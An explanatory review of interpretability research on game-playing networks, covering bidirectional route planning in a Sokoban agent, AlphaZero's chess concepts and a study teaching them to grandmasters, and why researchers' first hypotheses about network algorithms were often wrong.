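To test whether the agent follows the stored plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

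Those levels were simple and handmade. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, changing the plan at a single square in difficult standard levels. Edits to the box plan changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time, but edits to the agent's planned route worked only 7% of the time. The evidence that the network acts on its plan is therefore much stronger for boxes than for the agent's movement.

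### Routes that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues also watched how the arrows changed from one pass to the next. Some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at once. They compared this to parallel bidirectional search.

Backward planning was an unexpected thing for this network to learn. DRC computes forward from the board to a move, and it only experiences moves in the order they happen. The most common planning algorithms in reinforcement learning, such as Leela's tree search, also work forward from the current position, one position at a time. Bush and colleagues note that backward planning has become much less popular in modern systems.

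In hindsight, the network's design makes the procedure easy to learn. A kernel can pass information left as easily as right, so the same mechanism can extend a route from either end. Each kernel also acts on every square at once.

The network's bidirectional planning is not easy to discover, even with the right question. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question from the 2025 study, without its results or web access. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings but missed the bidirectional planning.

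The original evidence of how the network plans was a set of examples, mostly from handmade levels. Researchers had to look at the weights to show how the network extends its routes.

### Channels, kernels and a short corridor

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. Many individual channels each represent one direction. In a "push right" channel, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as "path channels", which hold the planned routes of the boxes and the agent. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

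The kernels between these channels extend a route by one square at a time. Imagine a corridor of six squares, with a box on square 1, a target on square 6 and the agent to the left of the box. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This is an idealised version of what happens in the "push right" channel:

| Update | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
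| Start | → | | | | → | |
| First | → | → | | → | → | |
| Second | → | → | → | → | → | |

At the start, the network detects the box and the target and marks the squares from which the first and last pushes would happen. A forward kernel then copies each mark one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies each mark one square to the left. The two halves of the path meet on square 3 after two updates, while extending the path from the box alone would take four.

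The kernels would also mark the square to the left of the box and square 6, which would mean pushing the box past the target. The network prevents this by adding negative values at the target and the box.

Walls produce negative values too, and these let the network abandon a route. Suppose square 4 is a wall and the box could also go down from square 1. The channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a strong "push right" on square 1 keeps "push down" weak. The route to the right grows through squares 2 and 3 until it reaches the wall, where the value turns negative. The backward kernel carries this negative value from square 4 to square 3, then to 2 and 1. Once this weakens "push right" on square 1, "push down" can take over.

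Other kernels let a route turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it.

Several experiments support this account. In one level, the researchers made the negative values near a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then made the same change in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan was fading next to a negative value. The change stopped the fading 85% of the time in channels for distant moves, but only 49% of the time in channels for moves within about ten steps. The lower figure counts less against this account because negative values in those channels also come from the competition between directions.

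Taufeeque and colleagues ran a better test of the account by using it to fix a failure. DRC trained on small boards, and on larger ones its routes fade before the two ends meet. If the kernels extend a route, strengthening them should help. The unmodified network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15 squares. After the researchers multiplied the weights that update its memory by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 × 25. They also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random initial weights.

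### Walking in circles to gain time

If plans take time to form, an agent that moves too early may make a level unsolvable before its plan is ready. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. They proposed that this gives the network time to compute, even though each step reduces its reward.

Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. At the start of a loop, the box probe scored 51%, compared with 68% at matching moments in other levels. Its score improved 60% faster per step during loops. Making the agent wait six steps at the beginning removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced individual loops with waits of the same length, the agent then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

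The researchers also trained new networks that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the networks stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training favoured the delay itself, although the researchers think a small share of loops are accidents.

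None of this means that the network tracks whether it is stalling. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop did little better than always predicting "yes".

The loops probably also explain the 2019 result that forcing the agent to wait helped it. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it wasn't forced to wait.

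### How does one plan beat another?

The least understood part of the process is how the network evaluates competing plans. In one example from Bush and colleagues, the network first planned to push a box down into a corridor and then along it to a target. A few passes later, it had replaced this plan with a longer route. The shorter route would have failed because the box would have kept the agent from reaching the side it had to push from. Negative values at walls don't obviously explain this correction, since no wall blocked the box's path.

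In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signals that rate each plan by its expected reward and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

Their 2025 paper gives a partial answer. The network can represent two routes for the same box at once, and the stronger one suppresses the other. The shorter route usually wins, apparently because it connects sooner rather than because the network calculates its length. To test this, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter one.

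Taufeeque and colleagues still describe the network as a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They compare the numbers in the path channels to estimates of how good each move is, but acknowledge that the numbers omit the penalty for each step. Whether this counts as search depends on whether it is enough for growing routes to compete, or the network must also compare their predicted results.

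Their account leaves other behaviour unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what triggers the switch. Shifting the agent's starting position by one square can change which plan it follows, for no apparent reason. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, although Bush and colleagues saw it correct such conflicts elsewhere. The researchers also could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

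It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends beyond DRC. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a Sokoban network without memory also represents future box moves and gets about 80% of them right 50 steps ahead. That network has to plan from scratch before every move, and the researchers have not examined whether it uses similar kernels to do this.

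## Does AlphaZero know chess ideas that grandmasters do not?

The studies of Leela and Sokoban examined how a network gets from a position to a move. Researchers have also studied what AlphaZero, the system Leela imitates, has learned to recognise in a position, and whether this includes anything the best human players have missed. A discovery of this kind would concern the network's representations more than its algorithm, because a network could recognise something no human has named and still use it in an ordinary way.

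AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. Its network starts with random weights and plays against itself with the help of a tree search. Like Leela's network, it learns to predict the result of the game and the moves that the search ranks highly. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined networks that had trained this way for up to a million steps.

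### Looking for concepts that already have names

McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. For example, a rule could give 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They borrowed some rules from Stockfish, such as its score for king safety, and programmed another 116 themselves.

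They then trained a linear probe for each concept, at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. Many concepts were hard to read from the raw board or from an untrained network, but the probes improved quickly after about 32,000 training steps. The team also estimated how much each kind of piece contributes to AlphaZero's forecast. By about 128,000 steps, the estimates were close to the values beginners learn from books. AlphaZero had apparently rediscovered much of human chess knowledge, although probes alone can't show that it uses it.

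This approach can't reveal a concept that is missing from the list, so it would miss any idea AlphaZero has that no human has named. McGrath and colleagues had some reason to think their list was incomplete. The probes typically stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 layers, so the later layers were either choosing a move or computing something the list didn't cover. When the team split the activations into recurring patterns without using any labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

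Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a chess transformer with 270 million weights. Probes for human concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deeper ones. The researchers call the deeper representations "alien", but a more ordinary explanation is that late layers may drop information the network no longer needs to choose a move, or store it in a form that linear probes can't read, as Othello-GPT does with the colours of discs.

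### Extracting a candidate concept

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts without a predefined list. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and contains nothing superfluous. They represent each concept as a direction in the activations of one layer of the network. This assumes that AlphaZero stores concepts linearly, for which they cite Nanda's blog post on Othello, among other evidence.

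The researchers looked for concepts that motivate a plan. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a favoured line of play and some inferior lines. If a concept motivates the favoured line, the network's activations should lie further in the concept's direction along that line than along the inferior ones.

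Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activations after *t* moves of the favoured line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activations after *t* moves of an inferior one. The method finds the vector *v* that solves this problem:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

Here *v* · *z* is the sum of the activations weighted by the entries of *v*. Minimising the sizes of the entries sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Inferior lines that branch off later add further inequalities. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequalities are reversed.

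Suppose a layer had only three activations and each line lasted two moves:

| | Favoured line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 2, 3) | (0, 3, −2) |
| After move 2 | (1, 6, 3) | (3, 2, 3) | (−2, 4, 0) |

The inequalities need a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy them all. If the favoured line must score at least 1 higher after each move, the solution is (0, ⅓, 0), which gives it a lead of 1 after the first move and 1⅓ after the second. Only the second activation is higher on the favoured line after both moves, so the solution gives the other two zero weight.

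One of the layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, so some vector will separate almost any two lines of play, whether or not the difference reflects a concept. Finding such a vector is therefore weak evidence of a concept by itself, and a lot depends on how the researchers filtered the results.

### Filtering for useful and new concepts

For each vector, the team searched for other positions where the same inequalities hold, which they called prototypes. If the vector represents a real concept, a weaker player should be able to learn it from some prototypes and apply it to others.

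The weaker player was an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, the team chose the latest version whose preferred move matched the final network's on less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this version to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

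The students learned faster from the prototypes. In the published examples, 50 passes through a small set of them brought a student to a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But these students also improved more on random positions than the comparison students, so the prototypes must have taught some general chess skill as well as the concept. This teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

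To measure novelty, the team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each set of games, they calculated the main directions in which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector from a limited number of those directions:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

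They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 original vectors would pass both filters.

A positive score means the concept's direction features more in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. This is some evidence of novelty, but grandmasters may understand an idea that seldom comes up in their games. The two sets of games also differ only modestly overall. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games span 8,269 dimensions and the human games 7,857.

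### Bishop to g5 or bishop to e3?

In one of the prototypes, a grandmaster chose to move White's bishop to e3 on move nine, a natural move that develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, again with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

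Black then castles, so the king stands behind that pawn. Exchanges on d4 leave White's queen on that square. Black moves a knight to g4, which uncovers a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight instead of moving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together.

According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better in the final position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. With the pawn still on h7, White would be losing. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness, and queen sacrifices are rare but familiar. The researchers were surprised that AlphaZero provoked a weakness to prepare a queen sacrifice, and did so for a long-term advantage instead of an immediate gain.

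In another prototype of the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that, in one variation, prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical chances against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic goals. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two examples share.

### The test with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases:

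1. The grandmaster solved the first set of puzzles without help.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without any description of the concepts.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Each player therefore saw 36 or 48 puzzles in total. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
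|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

(The journal article gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 points fits 7 of 16. So does the 44% in the earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).)

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for any eight whole-number gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error implies. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary.

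The paper also describes no comparison group for the grandmasters. The student networks had one, since some of them trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. An equivalent test for humans would show AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions to some of the grandmasters, then give all of them the same final puzzles.

### What did the grandmasters learn?

Without that comparison, the grandmasters may simply have learned what kind of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen puzzles in which AlphaZero rejects the natural move, a strong player will look harder for an odd one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for world-class players, who search for non-obvious ideas anyway. The first grandmaster's jump from 0 to 5 is hard to interpret because a player who got every puzzle wrong at first had the most to gain from knowing to look for odd moves.

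Chance may also have affected the results. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one set could easily have been harder than the other.

Even if the players did learn from the prototypes, the ideas may be new combinations of old ones, as Schut and colleagues largely accept. They suggest that human players have fixed habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely. One grandmaster described a plan as useful but "not natural", which fits this explanation. Whether an unusual combination counts as a new concept depends partly on how "concept" is defined.

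AlphaZero may also simply calculate better in these positions, without having any special concept. The move to g5 works because of a particular sequence that leads to a queen sacrifice four moves later. A player who could see that far ahead would find the move without any new idea, and AlphaZero's search program helps it do that. The student networks are some evidence against this explanation, because the team compared their preferred moves without search. But a network can learn from examples which moves tend to work without representing the reason as one concept.

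The study is therefore reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's games contain ideas the best players can learn from. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts in the vectors. Both the students and the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, so their progress doesn't show that AlphaZero uses those vectors when it chooses a move.

### Other ways to learn from machines

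*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extended the comparison of good and bad lines to Leela. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach its concepts through conversation and quizzes. The learner would then predict whether a concept is present on a new board, which would test understanding more directly than asking for the best move.

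Some machine concepts may be impossible to teach. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" only for those that nobody can translate into human terms. The method used on AlphaZero is poorly suited to finding them because it is designed to select concepts that another player can learn from a few examples.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tried to explain engine moves in words. They had language models write short programs that each check for a feature on the board, and kept the programs whose features were more common in winning positions. To explain a move, they selected features that tend to appear after that move but not after a weaker alternative.

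Press and Golubev tested each explanation on new positions, including some in which the player starts with the right move but later loses the advantage. Eight language models scored an average of 7.9% when they explained moves without the new method. One explanation from Anthropic's Fable 5 relied on White's queen being on d1 and Black's on a5, which was still true after the advantage was gone. The new method raised the average to 23.5%. Fifteen titled players preferred its explanations 59.9% of the time, but the margin of error includes 50%. Many of the features are familiar, such as extra material or a pair of bishops, and Press and Golubev don't claim to reproduce the engine's reasoning.

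An experiment outside chess had the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacked. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,155 people who played a game in which the best strategy is to accept early losses for larger rewards later. The players formed 30 groups, each with five generations that learned from the one before. In 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had found this strategy. People learned it in all 15 of these groups, and in nine of them some players in every later generation still used it. In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it. People can learn and pass on a strategy they would rarely find themselves, but this one is much easier to put into words than AlphaZero's plans.

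Evidence from professional play is mixed. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player. But *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that engines based on neural networks had not yet significantly affected the quality of the best players' moves. Chess players already had superhuman engines before AlphaZero, so they may have had less left to learn from it.

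In Go, where programs overtook humans only in 2016, the effect is easier to see. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) reports more innovation in human openings and better moves since then. Bilalić and colleagues also describe a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players who had no access to the new programs during army service did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

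## Why were the first hypotheses wrong, and how were better ones found?

Researchers searched AlphaZero for new concepts without using a list of candidates, because people can list only concepts they already have. Guesses about algorithms are limited in the same way. In most of the cases in this table, researchers tested the first hypothesis competently, but the better one was not among the options they tested.

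| Case | First hypothesis | What didn't fit | Better-supported account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, contents of squares | Black, white or empty, stored nonlinearly | A neuron that fired on alternate moves | Mine, theirs or empty, stored linearly |
| Othello, choice of moves | Board first, then moves | Late in the game, correct moves appeared before the correct board | A board built from many local rules, perhaps with shortcuts |
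| Modular addition, constant attention | Clock | The correct logit depended on *a* − *b* | Pizza |
| Modular addition, ordinary attention | Clock, with attention doing the multiplying | First-layer neurons formed a disc instead of a circle | Mostly the same disc as the pizza, with ReLU doing most of the multiplying |
| Permutations | Multiplying matrices | Neurons took only a few values, one per coset | Cosets, then finite sets of vectors |
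| Sums in language models | Column addition or memorised sums | Neurons responded to ranges and remainders | Many partial rules that read a periodic code |
| Months in Llama | Moving around a circle of 12 | Copied activations produced 14, not 2 | Ordinary addition, then conversion to a month |
| Chess without search | Pattern matching only | Changing a future move's square changed the current move | Some look-ahead in tactical positions |
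| Sokoban | Planning forward from the present | Routes also grew backward from targets | Routes that grow from both ends |

Most of these mistakes had more than one cause, and several would have been cheap to catch.

### Descriptions that suit people

Labelling Othello discs black and white describes the game as a spectator sees it. Before training a probe, researchers could have suspected that colour was an awkward variable for the network by checking whether it can change while the correct output stays the same. Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move changes every colour label but not the correct output, so colour is a poor candidate for a variable the network uses.

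Expecting a network to use human methods is a similar mistake. People add column by column and carry, and they tend to plan a box's route starting from the box. Both methods suit someone who does one thing at a time. A layer of neurons does many small calculations at once, so it can estimate a sum's size while working out the last digit, or extend a route from both the box and the target. It therefore helps to ask which procedures a given design can carry out easily. Nanda found his sense of which algorithms come naturally to a transformer very useful in the Othello project. Researchers can also check a hypothesis against a network's errors. For example, dropped carries failed to explain GPT-J's wrong answers.

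A description can also have the wrong level of detail. The earliest account of the permutation networks was too coarse. It described them as multiplying matrices, but Wu and colleagues point out that it treated the ReLU step, which would have to do the multiplying, as a black box. The coset account was too fine, because it described single neurons closely without explaining how they work together. Trying to rebuild a network from the description alone exposes both problems. The coset account, for example, leaves many of the weights unspecified and omits the bias, a fixed number that the networks add to each answer's logit.

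Whether two networks trained on modular addition use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues call the clock and the pizza one algorithm because they define an algorithm as a template that leaves the low-level steps open. Before comparing two networks, researchers can state which differences would make the algorithms distinct, which avoids some of this disagreement.

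### Conclusions that went beyond the evidence

The clock account came from transformers with ordinary attention, and it does not apply to every small network that places numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm by changing one part of the design and repeating the measurements. McCracken and colleagues note that earlier studies concentrated on prime moduli and a few representative networks, which is a narrow base for claims about networks in general.

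Researchers also tend to assume that a network handles all its inputs in one way, and averaging results across inputs hides the exceptions. Othello-GPT usually computes the board state before its moves early in the game, and one attention head in Leela matters most for a particular kind of sacrifice. Researchers can find such exceptions by grouping the test inputs by anything that might matter, such as the move number or whether a sum involves a carry, and running the same experiment on each group.

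The months are the standard example of inferring a model's computation from the shape of its representations. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle where the model combines the month with the offset, and could not find it. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B, like the models in the 2024 study, can't do explicit addition modulo 7, 12 or 24. This failure makes the circular account less likely but doesn't refute it, since a model could have a modular adder that explicit questions fail to activate.

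Sometimes sound evidence for one hypothesis fits a rival just as well. Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication in the permutation networks was equally consistent with cosets. They then made a version of the same mistake with their own interventions, which gave similar results on a network that can't use exact cosets. It would have helped to write down what the rival account predicts before running a test, and to run the test on a network for which the favoured account must be false.

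Stander and colleagues reported one measurement that better distinguishes the accounts. Neurons that deal with the same coset largely promote the same answers, with an average correlation of 81% between their output weights. For neurons that deal with different subgroups of the same type, such as the permutations that leave card 1 in place and those that leave card 2 in place, the correlation is about zero. Such neurons often use the same matrix representation, so the older account gives no reason to expect the difference.

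### Can experiments single out one algorithm?

Better tests can rule out candidate algorithms one at a time, but more than one may remain. Researchers call an algorithm identifiable if it is the only one compatible with the available evidence.

Behaviour alone cannot always show which algorithm a network uses. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with loops and one that passes signals along a chain. Both give the same outputs with the same probabilities when researchers read them at a fixed delay, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside the network can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average.

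Observing a network on ordinary inputs also can't always show how it works. If large digits are always red in the images a network receives, its accuracy can't show whether it responds to size or colour. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind for networks that read images of digits. However many observations an observer makes, any account they choose will mispredict at least 36% of a set of interventions on some network that fits all those observations.

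Looking inside a network helps, but the evidence may still fit many explanations of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks so small that the researchers could enumerate the possibilities. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, "*a* or *b*, but not both" always gives the same answer as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

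The researchers first worked from the network to the algorithm. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons' activations as logical steps. They then worked from the algorithm to the network, taking two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the formulas' intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

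These numbers probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a wrong reading has few chances to fail. The number of readings fell as they trained one network to compute more such functions at once, up to four. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

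Researchers can also choose how to map a network to an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any mapping is allowed, one always exists. They also ran experiments on a three-layer network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear mappings, the intermediate comparisons were much harder to locate in the third layer, which is some evidence of where the network uses them. Flexible mappings gave an almost perfect match in every layer, so they did not provide this evidence.

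Their theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it doesn't guarantee that researchers could learn the mapping from limited data or that the mapping would work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues add that, as of August 2025, nobody knew of a pretrained language model that stores a causally relevant variable nonlinearly. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable default for language models. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences contain nonlinear representations, so a failed linear search doesn't show that a variable is missing.

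One response is to seek correct predictions without identifying a unique algorithm. *Certifying Interventional Agreement* starts with 64 candidate accounts and intervenes on the network until all the remaining candidates predict the same results for every intervention up to a chosen size. If the correct account was on the original list, those predictions must be right, even if several candidates remain. The table of first hypotheses shows that this condition is hard to meet.

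He and colleagues settle for narrower claims, such as how many parts of a network carry a particular piece of information. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find how many units carry whether the count so far is odd or even, the researchers copied units' activations from another input and looked for the smallest set that made the output follow that input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, 19 needed three, and one needed four.

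They also studied six GPT-2-type language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ann". The models were 98.9–99.8% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while the other five, which differed from one another only in their random starting point, needed two each. When the researchers raised the required success rate to 95%, some of those five needed three. The measured size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the success rate researchers require.

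Claims like these can be tested at a larger scale. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered 223 claims in advance and certified 220 of them. But researchers can know that two heads carry an answer without knowing what procedure produced it.

### Illusions in probing and patching

Even when the evidence could distinguish between two accounts, interpretability tools may show something the network doesn't do. Nanda describes a case from his own work on Othello-GPT. He compared the output weights of neurons in layer 4 with his probe's directions for empty squares, and many neurons seemed dedicated to detecting when one particular square was empty. He planned to publish a graph of the result.

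He then realised that this result was strange, because finding the empty squares is easy and should not occupy so many later neurons. He had trained the probe after layer 6, where the network has already done much of the work of finding legal moves. Every legal square is empty, so the probe had probably learned to treat a high score for a move as evidence of an empty square. The neurons' weights matched the directions that raise the moves' logits even more closely than they matched the probe's directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8–0.9. A probe can thus pick up a quantity that is only correlated with the intended one. Comparing the probe's directions with those of the correlated quantity can reveal this.

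Patching has its own illusions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates one with a network that has three hidden neurons. Suppose the network's job is to copy its input to its output:

- Neuron 1 holds the input, but the output ignores it.
- Neuron 2 is always 0, but the output would count it twice.
- Neuron 3 holds the input, and the output counts it once.

For an input of 3, the neurons hold (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. For an input of 7, they hold (7, 0, 7). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction that weights neurons 1 and 2 equally. The runs differ by 4 in neuron 1 and by 0 in neuron 2, so the patch adds 2 to each. The neurons now hold (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

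In normal operation, the output depends only on neuron 3, although this result seems to prove that the network uses a number stored in neurons 1 and 2 together. The patch uses the variation in neuron 1 to switch on neuron 2, which is otherwise dormant. To detect this illusion, researchers can remove the part of the direction that the output ignores and patch again. Here that leaves only neuron 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect vanishes. They can also measure how much each part of the direction varies across ordinary inputs.

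According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, defenders of distributed alignment search replied that this does not make the affected results misleading, because the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control a model. That defence is good if the goal is control, but weaker if the goal is to learn which algorithm the network uses when nobody intervenes.

Learned directions can also exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz had a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, read movie reviews and complete them with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Just before the output, copying the model's whole state from a negative review to a positive one has exactly the same effect as changing the review itself. Copying a single learned direction had three times that effect. In six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

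One part of a network's state can have a larger effect than the whole state because other parts have opposite effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. If the whole state has an effect of +1 and one direction contributes +3, the rest must contribute about −2. A training objective that rewards larger effects will select such a direction, whether or not it isolates the concept better. Learned directions even had effects at places inside the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Researchers who report a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of copying the whole state at the same place.

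### How the better accounts were found

Nanda's post describes his research process, which was much less orderly than the published result. He was suspicious of the original Othello experiments because their tools seemed too powerful, and he thought simpler tools should have worked if the researchers had understood the representation. He suspected that the network stored simpler features linearly, but he did not know which ones. He played Othello against a computer, plotted how much each layer contributed to each move's score, and got stuck.

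He then looked at the attention heads and noticed that some attended only to every second move. This was a strong hint that the network keeps track of whose move it is, but he did not recognise it. Later he plotted how attention changed when he altered a move, and overlooked the alternating bands in that graph too. He had expected attention to be easier to understand than the MLP neurons, but it was harder.

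Nanda made progress by asking why one neuron mattered so much in one altered game, a question so narrow that he worried it would not generalise. The neuron gave him the idea that colours might be relative to whose turn it was. His instinct was to check more neurons but, partly because he was late for work, he went straight to training a probe, which tested the general idea directly. He still thought in terms of the "next" and "previous" player, and credits Chris Olah for the simpler "mine" and "theirs". He warns readers against generalising from the project because he thinks he was lucky.

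Stander and colleagues also started from an odd neuron, whose values clustered in a histogram. They could not tell by eye which subgroup a neuron matched, so they used a computer to test every neuron against every subgroup. This was feasible because S5 has only 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455. The method works when a complete list of candidates is known, but no such list exists for the ways a language model might add numbers.

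Other advances began with a failed prediction. If a network uses the clock algorithm, the correct logit should be the same for every pair of numbers, but in the network with constant attention it varied. Wu and colleagues learned that their account was incomplete when their proofs of accuracy failed. They argue that interventions and proofs are complementary, because a failed intervention is strong evidence against an account and a successful proof is strong evidence for one, while a successful intervention or a failed proof is only weak evidence.

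Sometimes researchers have to analyze groups of neurons instead of single ones. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated each neuron's main frequency from its values on all 59 × 59 pairs of inputs, then pooled the neurons with the same frequency before looking for a shape. They needed to pool neurons because one cannot tell from a single neuron whether its group forms a disc or a torus. Wu and colleagues likewise found their sets of vectors by comparing neurons with one another.

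Patching across tasks settled whether the network answers month questions by adding and then converting the result, or by moving around a circle. The two hypotheses predict the same answers to month questions but different answers in a plain sum. The method needs a second task that shares the disputed step and has an output that reveals it.

### How typical are the surprises?

Nobody seems to have counted how often a network's algorithm surprises the people who study it. That frequency can't be estimated from a list of well-known surprises, because networks that did what everyone expected are unlikely to be on it.

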